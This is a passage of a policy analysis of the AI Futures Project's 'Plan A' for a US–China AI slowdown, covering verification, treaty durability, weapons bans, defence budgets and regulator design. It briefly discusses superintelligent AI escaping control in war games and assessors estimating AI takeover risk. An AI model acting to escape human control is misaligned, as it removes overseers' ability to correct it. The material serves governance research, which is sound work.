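Almost everyone the 90 percent test flags is honest. The total number flagged wouldn't reveal the project either, because the project adds only 16 people to it, and chance alone would typically move it up or down by about 30. Repeating the test would help only if its mistakes were random, but an honest person who fails because they are nervous will probably fail again.

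The same test is much more useful on a small group of people who would have to know about a covert project. Suppose inspectors question 50 senior officials, 40 of whom would have to know if there were a project. The test would flag about 5 people if there were no project and about 37 if there were one. A government could respond by telling fewer officials or by training them to beat the test, but a project is harder to run if the country's own defence and energy ministers can't know about it. The choice of whom to question may therefore matter as much as the test's accuracy, and negotiators could make that choice now.

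A reliable lie detector would also be dangerous. A ruler who could test the loyalty of every general and judge could remove opponents before they organised. If only one government had the technology, it could question other countries' officials while refusing to have its own tested. The AI Futures Project still favours faster development, provided it is open enough to stop any one actor from capturing the technology.

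If every country has lie detectors, no government has a monopoly on them, but every dictator can use them at home. Publishing the designs would also help a covert project train its staff to pass the test. An agreement could reduce abuse by limiting questions to the subject of AI and letting the government of the person being tested attend, but neither rule would constrain a ruler testing his own officials.

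### How Plan A's methods compare with the alternatives

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six approaches, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. Three depend on equipment and three on people.

| Approach | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues | Closest part of Plan A or recent work |
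|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | New chips that stop without a rival's "continue" messages |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Inference-only retrofits |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Needs separate trusted computers for analysis | Monitoring of supply current |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Protections for whistleblowers, which Kokotajlo supports |
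| Interviews of staff | Depends on whether people can lie undetected | Lie detectors |
| National intelligence | Hard for third parties to check | Searches for covert projects |

The post focuses on equipment and on technologies that don't work yet, whereas Baker and colleagues think approaches based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect that the technical approaches could still be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. For a deal within the next two years, governments would therefore have to start with interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and add taps and sensors as they became ready.

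They would still want both kinds, because extra approaches add little if one trick defeats them all. A government that threatens its engineers' families can silence whistleblowers and coach the people whom inspectors interview, but it can't change the hashes that a tap has already sent abroad. If it finds a flaw in the taps, it still has to rely on everyone who knows about the flaw to keep quiet.

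## Whether the United States and China would agree and keep to a deal

Inspectors can catch a government that breaks the agreement, but both governments must first want an agreement and then keep wanting it for about eleven years. The AI Futures Project admits that it knows much more about AI than about its politics. According to 80,000 Hours, in July 2026 the project gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

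### What China would want

Kokotajlo doesn't think China would sign today. He said in the same interview that its leaders probably don't take loss of control over AI very seriously and think China will win in the long run anyway. He hopes at least one of these beliefs will change. Chinese leaders may see enough alarming incidents to start worrying about control, or realise that America's advantage in chips will keep it ahead until somebody has superintelligence.

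The second possibility depends on China being behind and knowing it. The blogger 1a3orn, in reply to the AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at about eight months and isn't sure it will grow. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, so it may not think it needs a very invasive agreement to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo conceded that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but said the United States would then have more. That doesn't help much, because both countries have to want a deal at the same time. The best time for a deal may be when neither government is confident of winning.

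The terms of the deal are another obstacle. Plan A gives China the algorithms and time to catch up, while the United States keeps more compute. Critics quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* think China might accept equality but not a deal that preserves American superiority, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If they are right about both countries, no terms would be acceptable to both. Nuclear arms control gives some support to their view of China, which has long refused to negotiate limits while the American and Russian arsenals are far larger than its own. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that Russia and China have turned down American offers of restraint even where they had asked for it, such as on missile defence. Kokotajlo treats the exact terms as open to bargaining, and Plan A would at least narrow the gap in compute.

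Friedman points out that the Chinese Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security. The Party could therefore fully understand the danger of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI that it controls to stronger AI that foreign auditors watch. More evidence about AI risk wouldn't change that preference. Better terms might not either, though the Party might find it easier to accept an agreement that exposed less to outsiders.

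Some influential people in China take the danger seriously. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces concern among the country's leading scientists back to about 2020. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper that warned of an intelligence explosion. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. But scientists don't set policy, and Chan's testimony suggests that officials mainly want to use AI throughout the economy. Such a government would give up little by not building superintelligence, and Plan A promises it plenty of ordinary AI. But it might see no reason to admit American inspectors to prevent something it isn't trying to do.

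Diplomacy in 2026 has produced talks but no limits on AI. In May, Chatham House's *The Trump–Xi summit* (2026) urged the American president to make cooperation on AI a priority, arguing that both governments increasingly recognise the threats. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that by September the two governments had said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

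China belongs to the G20, so the compact will be an easy way to test its position. Chinese support for human oversight in general would be weak evidence that China might accept Plan A, because almost any government can endorse that principle. Agreement to let foreigners carry out the independent checks would be much stronger evidence.

Even if China were willing to cooperate, it might struggle to prove its good faith. Kokotajlo points out that because of smuggling, the Chinese government may not know where all its chips are. American negotiators could reasonably suspect it of hiding any chips it couldn't account for.

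### How often such agreements fail

The follow-up post recommends looking more seriously at how often agreements decline. Astral Codex Ten cites START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and together lasted for decades, and contrasts them with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The table also includes the INF treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

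| Agreement | In operation | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988 to 2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START | 1994 to 2009 | 15 | It expired on schedule |
| New START | 2011 to 2023 | 12 | Russia suspended it, and it expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 to 2018 | 2 | The United States withdrew |

That makes three breakdowns in about 60 years of operation, or 5 percent a year. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent, and these four famous agreements are not a random sample. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which works out to 6.3 percent a year, close to the middle of that range.

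| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of lasting 6 years, to 2035 | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 89 percent | 82 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 percent | 74 percent | 60 percent | 36 percent |
| 6.3 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent | 27 percent |
| 10 percent | 53 percent | 35 percent | 12 percent |

If the deal has a 6.3 percent chance of ending each year, it has a 49 percent chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. Halving the yearly risk would raise this to 70 percent. Finishing the work in half the time would do the same, which is a reason not to let the slowdown last longer than safety requires.

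Larger studies give very different impressions depending on what they count. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties registered since 1945, or fewer than three for every ten treaties in about 60 years. But most of these treaties require much less of their members than Plan A would, and the count leaves out countries that stayed in a treaty and cheated.

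Military alliances are a harder test, because keeping the promise can mean going to war. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that between 1816 and 1944, allies kept their promises about 75 percent of the time when war came. If Plan A faced three crises that serious and had a 75 percent chance of surviving each time, its chance of surviving all three would be about 42 percent.

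### What would make this deal weaker or stronger

Governments tend to abandon agreements when the balance of power changes. Leeds and Savun (2007) found this for alliances in *Terminating Alliances*, and arms control offers similar examples. According to the Atlantic Council, the United States accepted New START partly because it and its allies had much stronger conventional forces than any likely enemy, an advantage the think tank says can no longer be safely assumed. PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* reports that the White House also complained that the INF treaty put the United States at a disadvantage to China and Iran, which had never joined.

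Plan A would leave out fewer important countries than the INF treaty did, since it brings in every country with a significant AI programme. But it would shift the balance between its two main members much faster than missiles did. Terms that seemed fair in 2029 could look foolish in Washington by 2033, once Chinese companies had caught up.

An AI deal would also leave less time to settle accusations. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF treaty in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. Meanwhile, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Russia replied with false accusations about an American missile defence system and exploited the worries of America's allies. Governments could spend five years arguing about missiles, but an intelligence explosion might take one year.

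Monitoring can stop while a treaty is still in force. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, although the treaty lasted almost six more years. If monitoring under Plan A stopped for that long, there would be enough time for a takeoff.

American elections add to the risk, because a deal signed in 2029 would have to last through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. President Obama never submitted the Iran deal to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump left it in 2018. Ratifying Plan A as a treaty would signal broader support, but it would take two thirds of the Senate, which would make the plan harder to adopt. A later president could still withdraw, as Trump did from the INF treaty.

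Kokotajlo gives two reasons for hoping that Plan A would last longer than earlier agreements. Each government has a selfish reason for restraint, because its own AI might turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. And the longer the deal lasted, the more ending it would hurt both countries, because their economies would come to depend on data centres that a breakdown would destroy.

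He compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted and spied on each other, but their officials stayed in constant contact about a shared task. He imagines hundreds of officials in each government doing the same for AI. But the wartime alliance fell apart soon after Germany's defeat, and an AI deal could also fall apart once the danger seemed to have passed. If Plan A prevented serious accidents for several years, politicians might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

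According to the Hoover Institution, the United States and Russia extended New START by five years at the last minute, then used up the time without negotiating a successor. As a precaution against a similar lapse, Plan A could have no end date and require long notice from any country that wanted to leave.

Even a deal that failed early might be worth having. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that the amount of safety work done during a slowdown matters more than its length. Five years of intensive research could therefore be worth more than ten years of waiting, as long as a breakdown didn't release all the compute built in the meantime.

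### Who decides when the governments disagree

1a3orn's other main objection to the AI Futures Project's scenario is that it explains in detail how each government could see and destroy the other's compute, but not how they would jointly decide what to allow. When the two presidents disagree about continual learning in 2031, they yell at each other until one gives way. The closest thing to a rule in the story is that practices get banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe.

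This could prevent a deal as well as damage an existing one. Leaders would be giving a rival the power to damage their economies without knowing what steps would come between a complaint and the destruction of the data centres. They would also worry that the rival might use the threat of destruction for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, for example, China might gain from destroying everyone's chips. A vote wouldn't solve the problem, because the two countries could tie and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

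Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He added that transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. That may be true once a deal exists, but it doesn't show why cautious officials would sign one.

A formal procedure for settling disputes can also fail. 1a3orn cites the World Trade Organization's system as an example of what agreements should provide, but it has had no working appeals body since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

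The Iran nuclear deal had a cleverer procedure for restoring sanctions. A complaint could pass through fixed stages in 35 days, after which the United Nations Security Council had 30 days to vote to keep sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the sanctions returned automatically, so no country could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

Plan A most needs to settle what happens while the governments disagree. If a disputed method stays legal until both agree to ban it, the government more willing to take risks gets its way. If it stays banned until both approve it, either government can block useful research to win concessions on trade. One compromise would be to suspend the method for 60 days while experts from both countries publish their findings. A government that still objected could extend the suspension, but would lose some of its permits for new chips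 each time. The agreement also needs penalties, such as closing a single data centre, that are milder than destruction.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, have drafted the full text of a different agreement, which lets an international body change its rules. Their task was easier in one respect, because their agreement would halt dangerous research and so leave fewer new methods to argue about. The AI Futures Project, which has already run about 100 war games, could find out which rules suit Plan A by asking former American and Chinese officials to act out the same dispute under each option.

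### Whether filtered transparency would be enough

American leaders would probably find total research transparency the hardest part of Plan A to accept. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher who strongly favours the idea, calls it "a very tall order". The government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the country would lose much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project therefore asks whether filtered transparency would be politically easier and still provide many of the same benefits.

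The scenario's supplement, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, distinguishes total transparency from filtered transparency. Under total transparency, researchers publish their work, and members of the public can also buy computing time at the research sites to run their own experiments on unfinished models. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site, where American and Chinese auditors can check what they do, and the public sees only reports that both governments have approved and perhaps redacted.

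However, the researchers can leave the site and will remember what they learned. The supplement predicts that people who regularly enter and leave such a site would report most of the algorithms to their governments. Filtering would thus hide research from the public and other companies more effectively than from China. It might reassure American companies about their competitors, but an American official who wants to keep algorithms from the Chinese government should still worry.

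It would also make regulation worse, because officials would have to rely on a small group of auditors and on company employees with an obvious interest in the outcome. A company that could keep a discovery about neuralese from its competitors would also have a reason to pursue it and to persuade regulators that it was safe.

The METR researcher's experience shows how much redaction can hide. When METR prepared a report on the risks at several AI companies, its staff had to justify each question in advance and couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a few staff members could see and discuss all the answers. When a wider group gained access, it raised many new considerations. The researcher still expects governments will probably have to settle for outside auditing.

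Filtering what companies publish leaks less to covert projects, and it may also encourage more honest research. A company that must publish everything might avoid studying its models' worst behaviour, but it might be willing to study it if only a few auditors would see the results.

Under filtered transparency, each government would therefore keep most of its ability to check the other, but the public would lose much of its ability to check both. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, so by its own reasoning this loss is large. A compromise would be to publish safety tests, incidents and the goals that companies train into their models, and to filter the methods that mainly make AI more efficient.

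Before anyone negotiates over redaction, researchers could measure how much harder it makes finding faults. They could take the training records of an old model and plant some faults in them, such as a hidden political bias or a safety test that is weaker evidence than it appears. One team would search the full records and another the redacted reports. If the second team found nearly as many faults, negotiators could offer redacted reports without giving up much safety.

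### Whether 2029 would be soon enough

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company.

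If top-expert AI arrived at the end of 2027 and takeoff went as fast as in the race branch, superintelligence could arrive before the 2028 presidential election. The president in the story makes the deal in 2029, which would probably be too late.

A slower takeoff might leave time for a deal in 2029, but that deal would be weaker. Less work would remain when it began, so a secret project could finish sooner, and Plan A might no longer allow a decade to solve alignment.

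The forecasts could be wrong, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later in the past. But preparing for an earlier deal has little downside compared with missing the chance. Either today's leaders would have to make that deal, or American rules would have to slow the AI companies until the next president could make it. Kokotajlo now favours starting with domestic rules in any case.

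In the AI Futures Project's war games, the United States and China quite often agree to shut down AI, but usually only after a superintelligent AI has escaped control. A less extreme accident might be enough to get them to agree. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, only 9 percent of the experts surveyed expected an AI accident to have minimal consequences for how countries govern AI. The two governments could draft a short emergency agreement now to use after such an accident. It would need to name the sites that must stop training, the inspectors who could enter them within days, and the conditions for starting again.

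## AI weapons and the defence budget

A government that kept every promise about training could still use its finished models to design weapons. Plan A's monitoring would do little to stop it, because equipment that restricts a data centre to inference doesn't reveal whether an approved model is working on a vaccine or a missile. In its follow-up post, the AI Futures Project therefore asks whether the United States and China should agree to limit "AI superweapons", meaning weapons that advanced AI makes possible and that could upset the military balance. A country that secretly breaks a ban may gain an advantage over every country that complies, but without a ban the United States and China may start an arms race that "could destroy the planet".

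### When a ban is safer than an arms race

A ban is dangerous if a country can finish a weapon before its rivals find out and respond. Suppose the weapon takes L years to develop, a rival needs T years to respond, and inspectors have a chance q of discovering the programme in any given year. Discovery helps only if it comes in the first L − T years. If v is the chance that a government tries to cheat, and s is the chance that defences stop the finished weapon, then:

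risk under a ban = v × (1 − q)^(L − T) × (1 − s)

The table shows this risk for made-up values, with a 50 percent chance that somebody cheats and no defence.

| Yearly chance of discovery | 2 years in which discovery helps | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 41 percent | 30 percent | 17 percent |
| 30 percent | 25 percent | 8 percent | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | 13 percent | 2 percent | under 0.1 percent |

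If an open arms race had a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the ban would be safer in six of the nine cases. It would be the worse choice for weapons that are both quick to build and hard to spot. This comparison treats a cheater's victory as being as bad as a catastrophic war. If a cheater's victory were half as bad, the ban would roughly match or beat the race in every case.

Better defences lower the risk under both policies, so by themselves they don't show which policy is safer. They favour a race if defenders can stop only weapons they have already studied, and a ban if attackers who work in the open can design around the defences. Strong defences also make cheating less rewarding, which should lower v.

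Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. That is a good reason to expect governments to cheat. But it also makes an unrestrained race more dangerous, so whether arms control is a mistake depends partly on how likely cheaters are to be caught.

### Two treaties from 1972

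The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons that are easy to hide, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

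The Soviet programme thus went largely unexposed for about 15 years, but it gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, mainly because both superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons. A secret weapon that could disable nuclear forces would be much more dangerous.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each superpower to two missile defence sites, and later to one. Missile defence needs enormous radars, which satellites can see. In 1983 the United States spotted a forbidden radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

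This treaty restricted defence because a country with a good shield might strike first, expecting to stop whatever its enemy had left to fire back. The enemy would build more missiles in response to the shield. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and in January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger missile shield called Golden Dome. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, counts Golden Dome among the signs that nuclear powers are choosing deterrence over cooperation.

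Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that arms control has succeeded only between equals. The missile treaty fits that claim better than the biological convention, whose more than 180 members differ greatly in strength, though nobody can be sure they all comply.

### Weapons that expert-level AI might make possible

The post asks for concrete routes to superweapons "with AIs in the human range" because Plan A holds AI at that level from 2035 to 2040. This limit is only partly reassuring. Each AI would be no better than a top expert, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they would be faster and cheaper, and that their population would double once or twice a year. AIs could do much more thinking, but factories and physical tests would still take time. Researchers could therefore sort the routes by how much building and testing each one needs, since inspectors could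 find that work.

Some of the most important ways AI could destabilise international security may not involve weapons. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers how faster science could expose submarines and upset nuclear deterrence by 2040. Countries rely on hidden submarines to retaliate after a surprise attack, so better sensors could be as destabilising as a new missile. A treaty that listed only weapons would not cover those sensors.

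Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI would probably be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare. He also considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. Both views suggest that governments would have to rely mainly on defence against the weapons that are easiest to hide, such as cyberweapons, which can be made without a factory.

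The balance of offence and defence is how much a defender has to spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, observes that American weapons often cost orders of magnitude more than the systems they attack or defend against. If defence costs 100 times as much as attack, $100 trillion spent on defence could cancel only $1 trillion spent on attack.

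Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in 2019 that as both sides invest more, the balance may shift towards attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently. Attackers can exploit only the flaws that defenders have missed. If each side finds 10 percent, attackers can exploit 9 flaws. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50 percent, and falls to 1 at 99 percent. AI that is good at finding flaws could therefore make software less safe for a while and much safer later, provided that defenders fix what they find.

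The route to safety is less clear in biology, because human bodies can't be updated like software. Kokotajlo thinks most misuse of AI by weak groups is manageable, but he singles out bioweapons, where offence may beat defence. It may also be hard to tell who is responsible for an outbreak. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that the think tank RAND ran with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. In its first weeks, such an outbreak could look much like an attack, and a government that retaliated too soon might start a war over a laboratory accident.

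Because of these differences, a single rule for all AI weapons would work poorly. Governments could ban systems that need large, visible sites, as the missile treaty did, and rely on defences against cyberattacks. For biological weapons they probably need both a ban and defences, since the ban is hard to enforce and a violation could have global consequences. To test this approach, weapons and intelligence experts could estimate L, T and q for each route, along with the cost of defence. They would have to keep the technical details secret but could publish the ranges.

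Political obstacles could still rule out the best policy. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that separates military from civilian uses. That separation would be difficult in Plan A, where the same models serve both.

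In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than other AI agreements. The presidents' promise is a modest start, because neither side can easily check whether a person or a program made a decision inside the other's command system.

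### Deterrence by sabotage

If governments can't agree on a ban, they might still restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, a state would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs. If those failed, it could attack power stations or data centres.

Sabotage could also help enforce a weapons ban by shortening the time a rival needs to respond. Building an equivalent weapon might take two years, but disabling a data centre might take weeks. Inspectors would then have nearly two more years to discover a weapons programme while a rival could still respond. If they had a 30 percent chance of discovering it each year, the extra time would roughly halve the risk under the ban.

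Iran's nuclear programme suggests that the effect may not last. The Stuxnet computer worm, which press reports attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Perry World House says that later American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away have not succeeded so far.

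Sabotage might work even less well against AI, because copies of a model or a finished weapon design could survive elsewhere. The threat of sabotage also depends on both sides agreeing about what would justify an attack. A training run for a medical model and one for a military model may look the same from outside, and an attack on the wrong one could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Plan A puts data centres within a rival's reach, but that wouldn't help either government identify which project to attack.

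### Where the $100 trillion comes from

The post also asks for an "ambitious D/acc plan" that spends $100 trillion on defence in the mid-2030s. D/acc is short for defensive acceleration, the idea that people should speed up technologies that protect against attack more than those that help attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, coined the term in 2023. He also uses the "d" for decentralised and democratic, because he wants defences that don't give one authority control over everybody else.

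The budget depends on very fast economic growth. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, AIs and robots enrich the United States so quickly that it can pay every citizen a growing dividend and still devote "a small fraction" to this kind of defence. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s.

At an even pace, that growth would be 70 percent a year. World output would rise from roughly $120 trillion today to about $1,700 trillion in 2035, and $100 trillion would be 6 percent of that year's total. The post doesn't specify how many years the money should cover, but spread over five years, it would be a little over 1 percent of 2035 output each year. If the world economy instead kept growing at 3 percent a year, $100 trillion would be nearly two thirds of world output in 2035. The Stockholm International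 Peace Research Institute put world military spending in 2024 at $2.7 trillion.

### What the money could buy

Published plans for defence against pandemics and cyberattacks cost far less. The table uses estimates from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert panel (2021); the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank (2022); the research firm Gartner (2025); and the White House (2024). The last three rows are rough calculations with assumed prices.

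| Ten years of spending | Basis | Cost in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| American biodefence programme | The commission's $10 billion a year | $0.1 |
| Pandemic preparedness worldwide | $31 billion a year, from the WHO and World Bank | $0.3 |
| Cybersecurity worldwide | Gartner's forecast for 2026, $240 billion, repeated every year | $2.4 |
| Quantum-resistant encryption for US federal agencies | The White House's estimate of $7.1 billion | $0.007 |
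| Air cleaning in every building | 240 billion square metres at $20 each | $4.8 |
| A reusable respirator for everyone | 8.3 billion people at $30 each | $0.25 |
| A year of emergency food for everyone | $1 per person per day | $3 |

These items add up to about $11 trillion, even with the overlap between some of them double-counted. Nearly nine tenths of the budget would be left.

There is good evidence that some of these measures work. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. Ultraviolet lamps can make the air in a room safer whatever germ is in it. Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Peru to guinea pigs and found that 35 percent became infected when the lamps were off and 9.5 percent when they were on. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, adds rapid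 tests that detect infections without anyone requesting them, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He argues that such defences make a "clean victory" by a hostile AI much less realistic.

Software shows similar promise. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors, a common source of security flaws, had fallen from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in five years, after its programmers began writing new code in safer languages. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and fixed 43, for an average of about $152 per task.

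A software patch protects only those who install it. Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, but the attack still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service. The trusts needed staff to update old equipment without interrupting care, and more money for finding flaws would not have helped them much.

### What a real allocation would have to decide

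A planner would first have to work out what money can't speed up. Vaccine trials take time because immune systems take time to respond, and work inside buildings can't start until the owners let workers in. Measures that protect people without requiring them to do anything, such as clean air and automatic software updates, are likely to be politically easier than mask rules or compulsory vaccination.

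The planner would also have to decide whom to protect. A country that vaccinated only its own population against an unknown disease might appear to be preparing to use that disease. Missile shields have long raised the same kind of suspicion. Sharing the vaccine would remove much of that suspicion and help stop outbreaks abroad. Disclosing software flaws is riskier, because attackers could use them before everyone had installed the fixes. Defenders would therefore have to repair the most important systems first.

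The same budget is supposed to cover defence against AI-driven manipulation, but there is no comparable price list for it. The remaining money might go to stronger power grids, shelters or military defences. Each needs its own estimate of how much risk a further trillion dollars would remove.

The timing of the spending matters more than the total. A secret project or a terrorist group won't wait until 2035, and the cheapest measures don't depend on explosive growth. The $31 billion a year for pandemic preparedness is less than 0.03 percent of today's world output. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion. If a similar pandemic has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, the expected US loss is $320 billion a year, and the commission's $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by about 3 percent.

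The plan would therefore be most useful if it listed what to buy with $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion. Governments could start on the $100 billion list now, while the $100 trillion list would matter only if the growth in the scenario happened.

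## How the United States would regulate AI at home

As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and there is no single global regulator. American officials would therefore have to make American companies obey a treaty. The AI Futures Project asks for a better design for the American regulator. The regulator should judge evidence well, resist capture by industry, and give its staff good incentives to do their jobs properly. It should also be one that the people who now hold power would be willing to create.

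### The regulator the authors propose

Plan A relies on safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, gives the fullest account of who would judge these arguments. The government would appoint several outside bodies as risk assessors and give each the same access as a company's employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and keep each company's average below a ceiling.

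Several assessors are less likely to share a blind spot than the staff of one agency, and under total research transparency anyone could check their reasoning. But nobody has a record of estimating such risks accurately, and the group notes that METR's risk report on AI companies contains no numerical estimates. Averaging also gives the most worried assessor a lot of influence. If three assessors with equal weights put the monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the average is 3.7 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the third. The government could instead weight assessors by how well they predict things it can check within months, such as the next model's capabilities.

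A company above the ceiling would have a strong incentive to win over or discredit that third assessor. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns policy against the public interest. Fifteen named agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems officials work on. Assessors would be vulnerable to this because they would learn about the technology mainly from the people they were judging.

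The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one of the best safety records of any regulator. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident killed more than one person on a large American passenger airliner. But the FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software, and that some employees who acted for the FAA had not passed on what they knew. Plan A's assessors would avoid this problem only if companies could neither choose them nor pay them directly.

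Aviation also has a separate agency that investigates crashes and can blame the FAA. By contrast, President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI gives one body the power to both set and verify standards. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that this leaves no outside experts in a position to catch errors.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, may become the model for an AI regulator. Brokers fund it and hold some of its board seats, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI on 14 July 2026, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Six days later, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the White House was considering one, after technology leaders complained that the government's recent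 moves to slow new models had been ad hoc.

FINRA's record is mixed. Its predecessor began publishing corporate bond trades in 2002, and Hendrik Bessembinder and colleagues estimated in 2006 that this had cut trading costs by about half for the bonds covered. This gives some support to Plan A's reliance on transparency. But FINRA's own review found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had given credible warnings about certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford, whose $7 billion fraud continued until 2009.

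The industry would fund and help run a body like FINRA, which would make it acceptable to those in power but also easy to capture. One compromise would be to pay assessors from a levy on all AI companies and have the government assign them at random, so that no company would have leverage over its own assessor.

Either kind of regulator needs some way to stop a company. Brokers can't deal with the public unless they join FINRA, and the AI Now Institute argues that the Food and Drug Administration gets its power from approving drugs before companies can market them. A check before sale would come too late for Plan A, because a company could start an intelligence explosion with models it never sells. The June order created a 30-day review period. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes one reaction that this was a reasonable compromise, but that how much the government can see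 inside the companies matters more.

### Four ways to slow the companies

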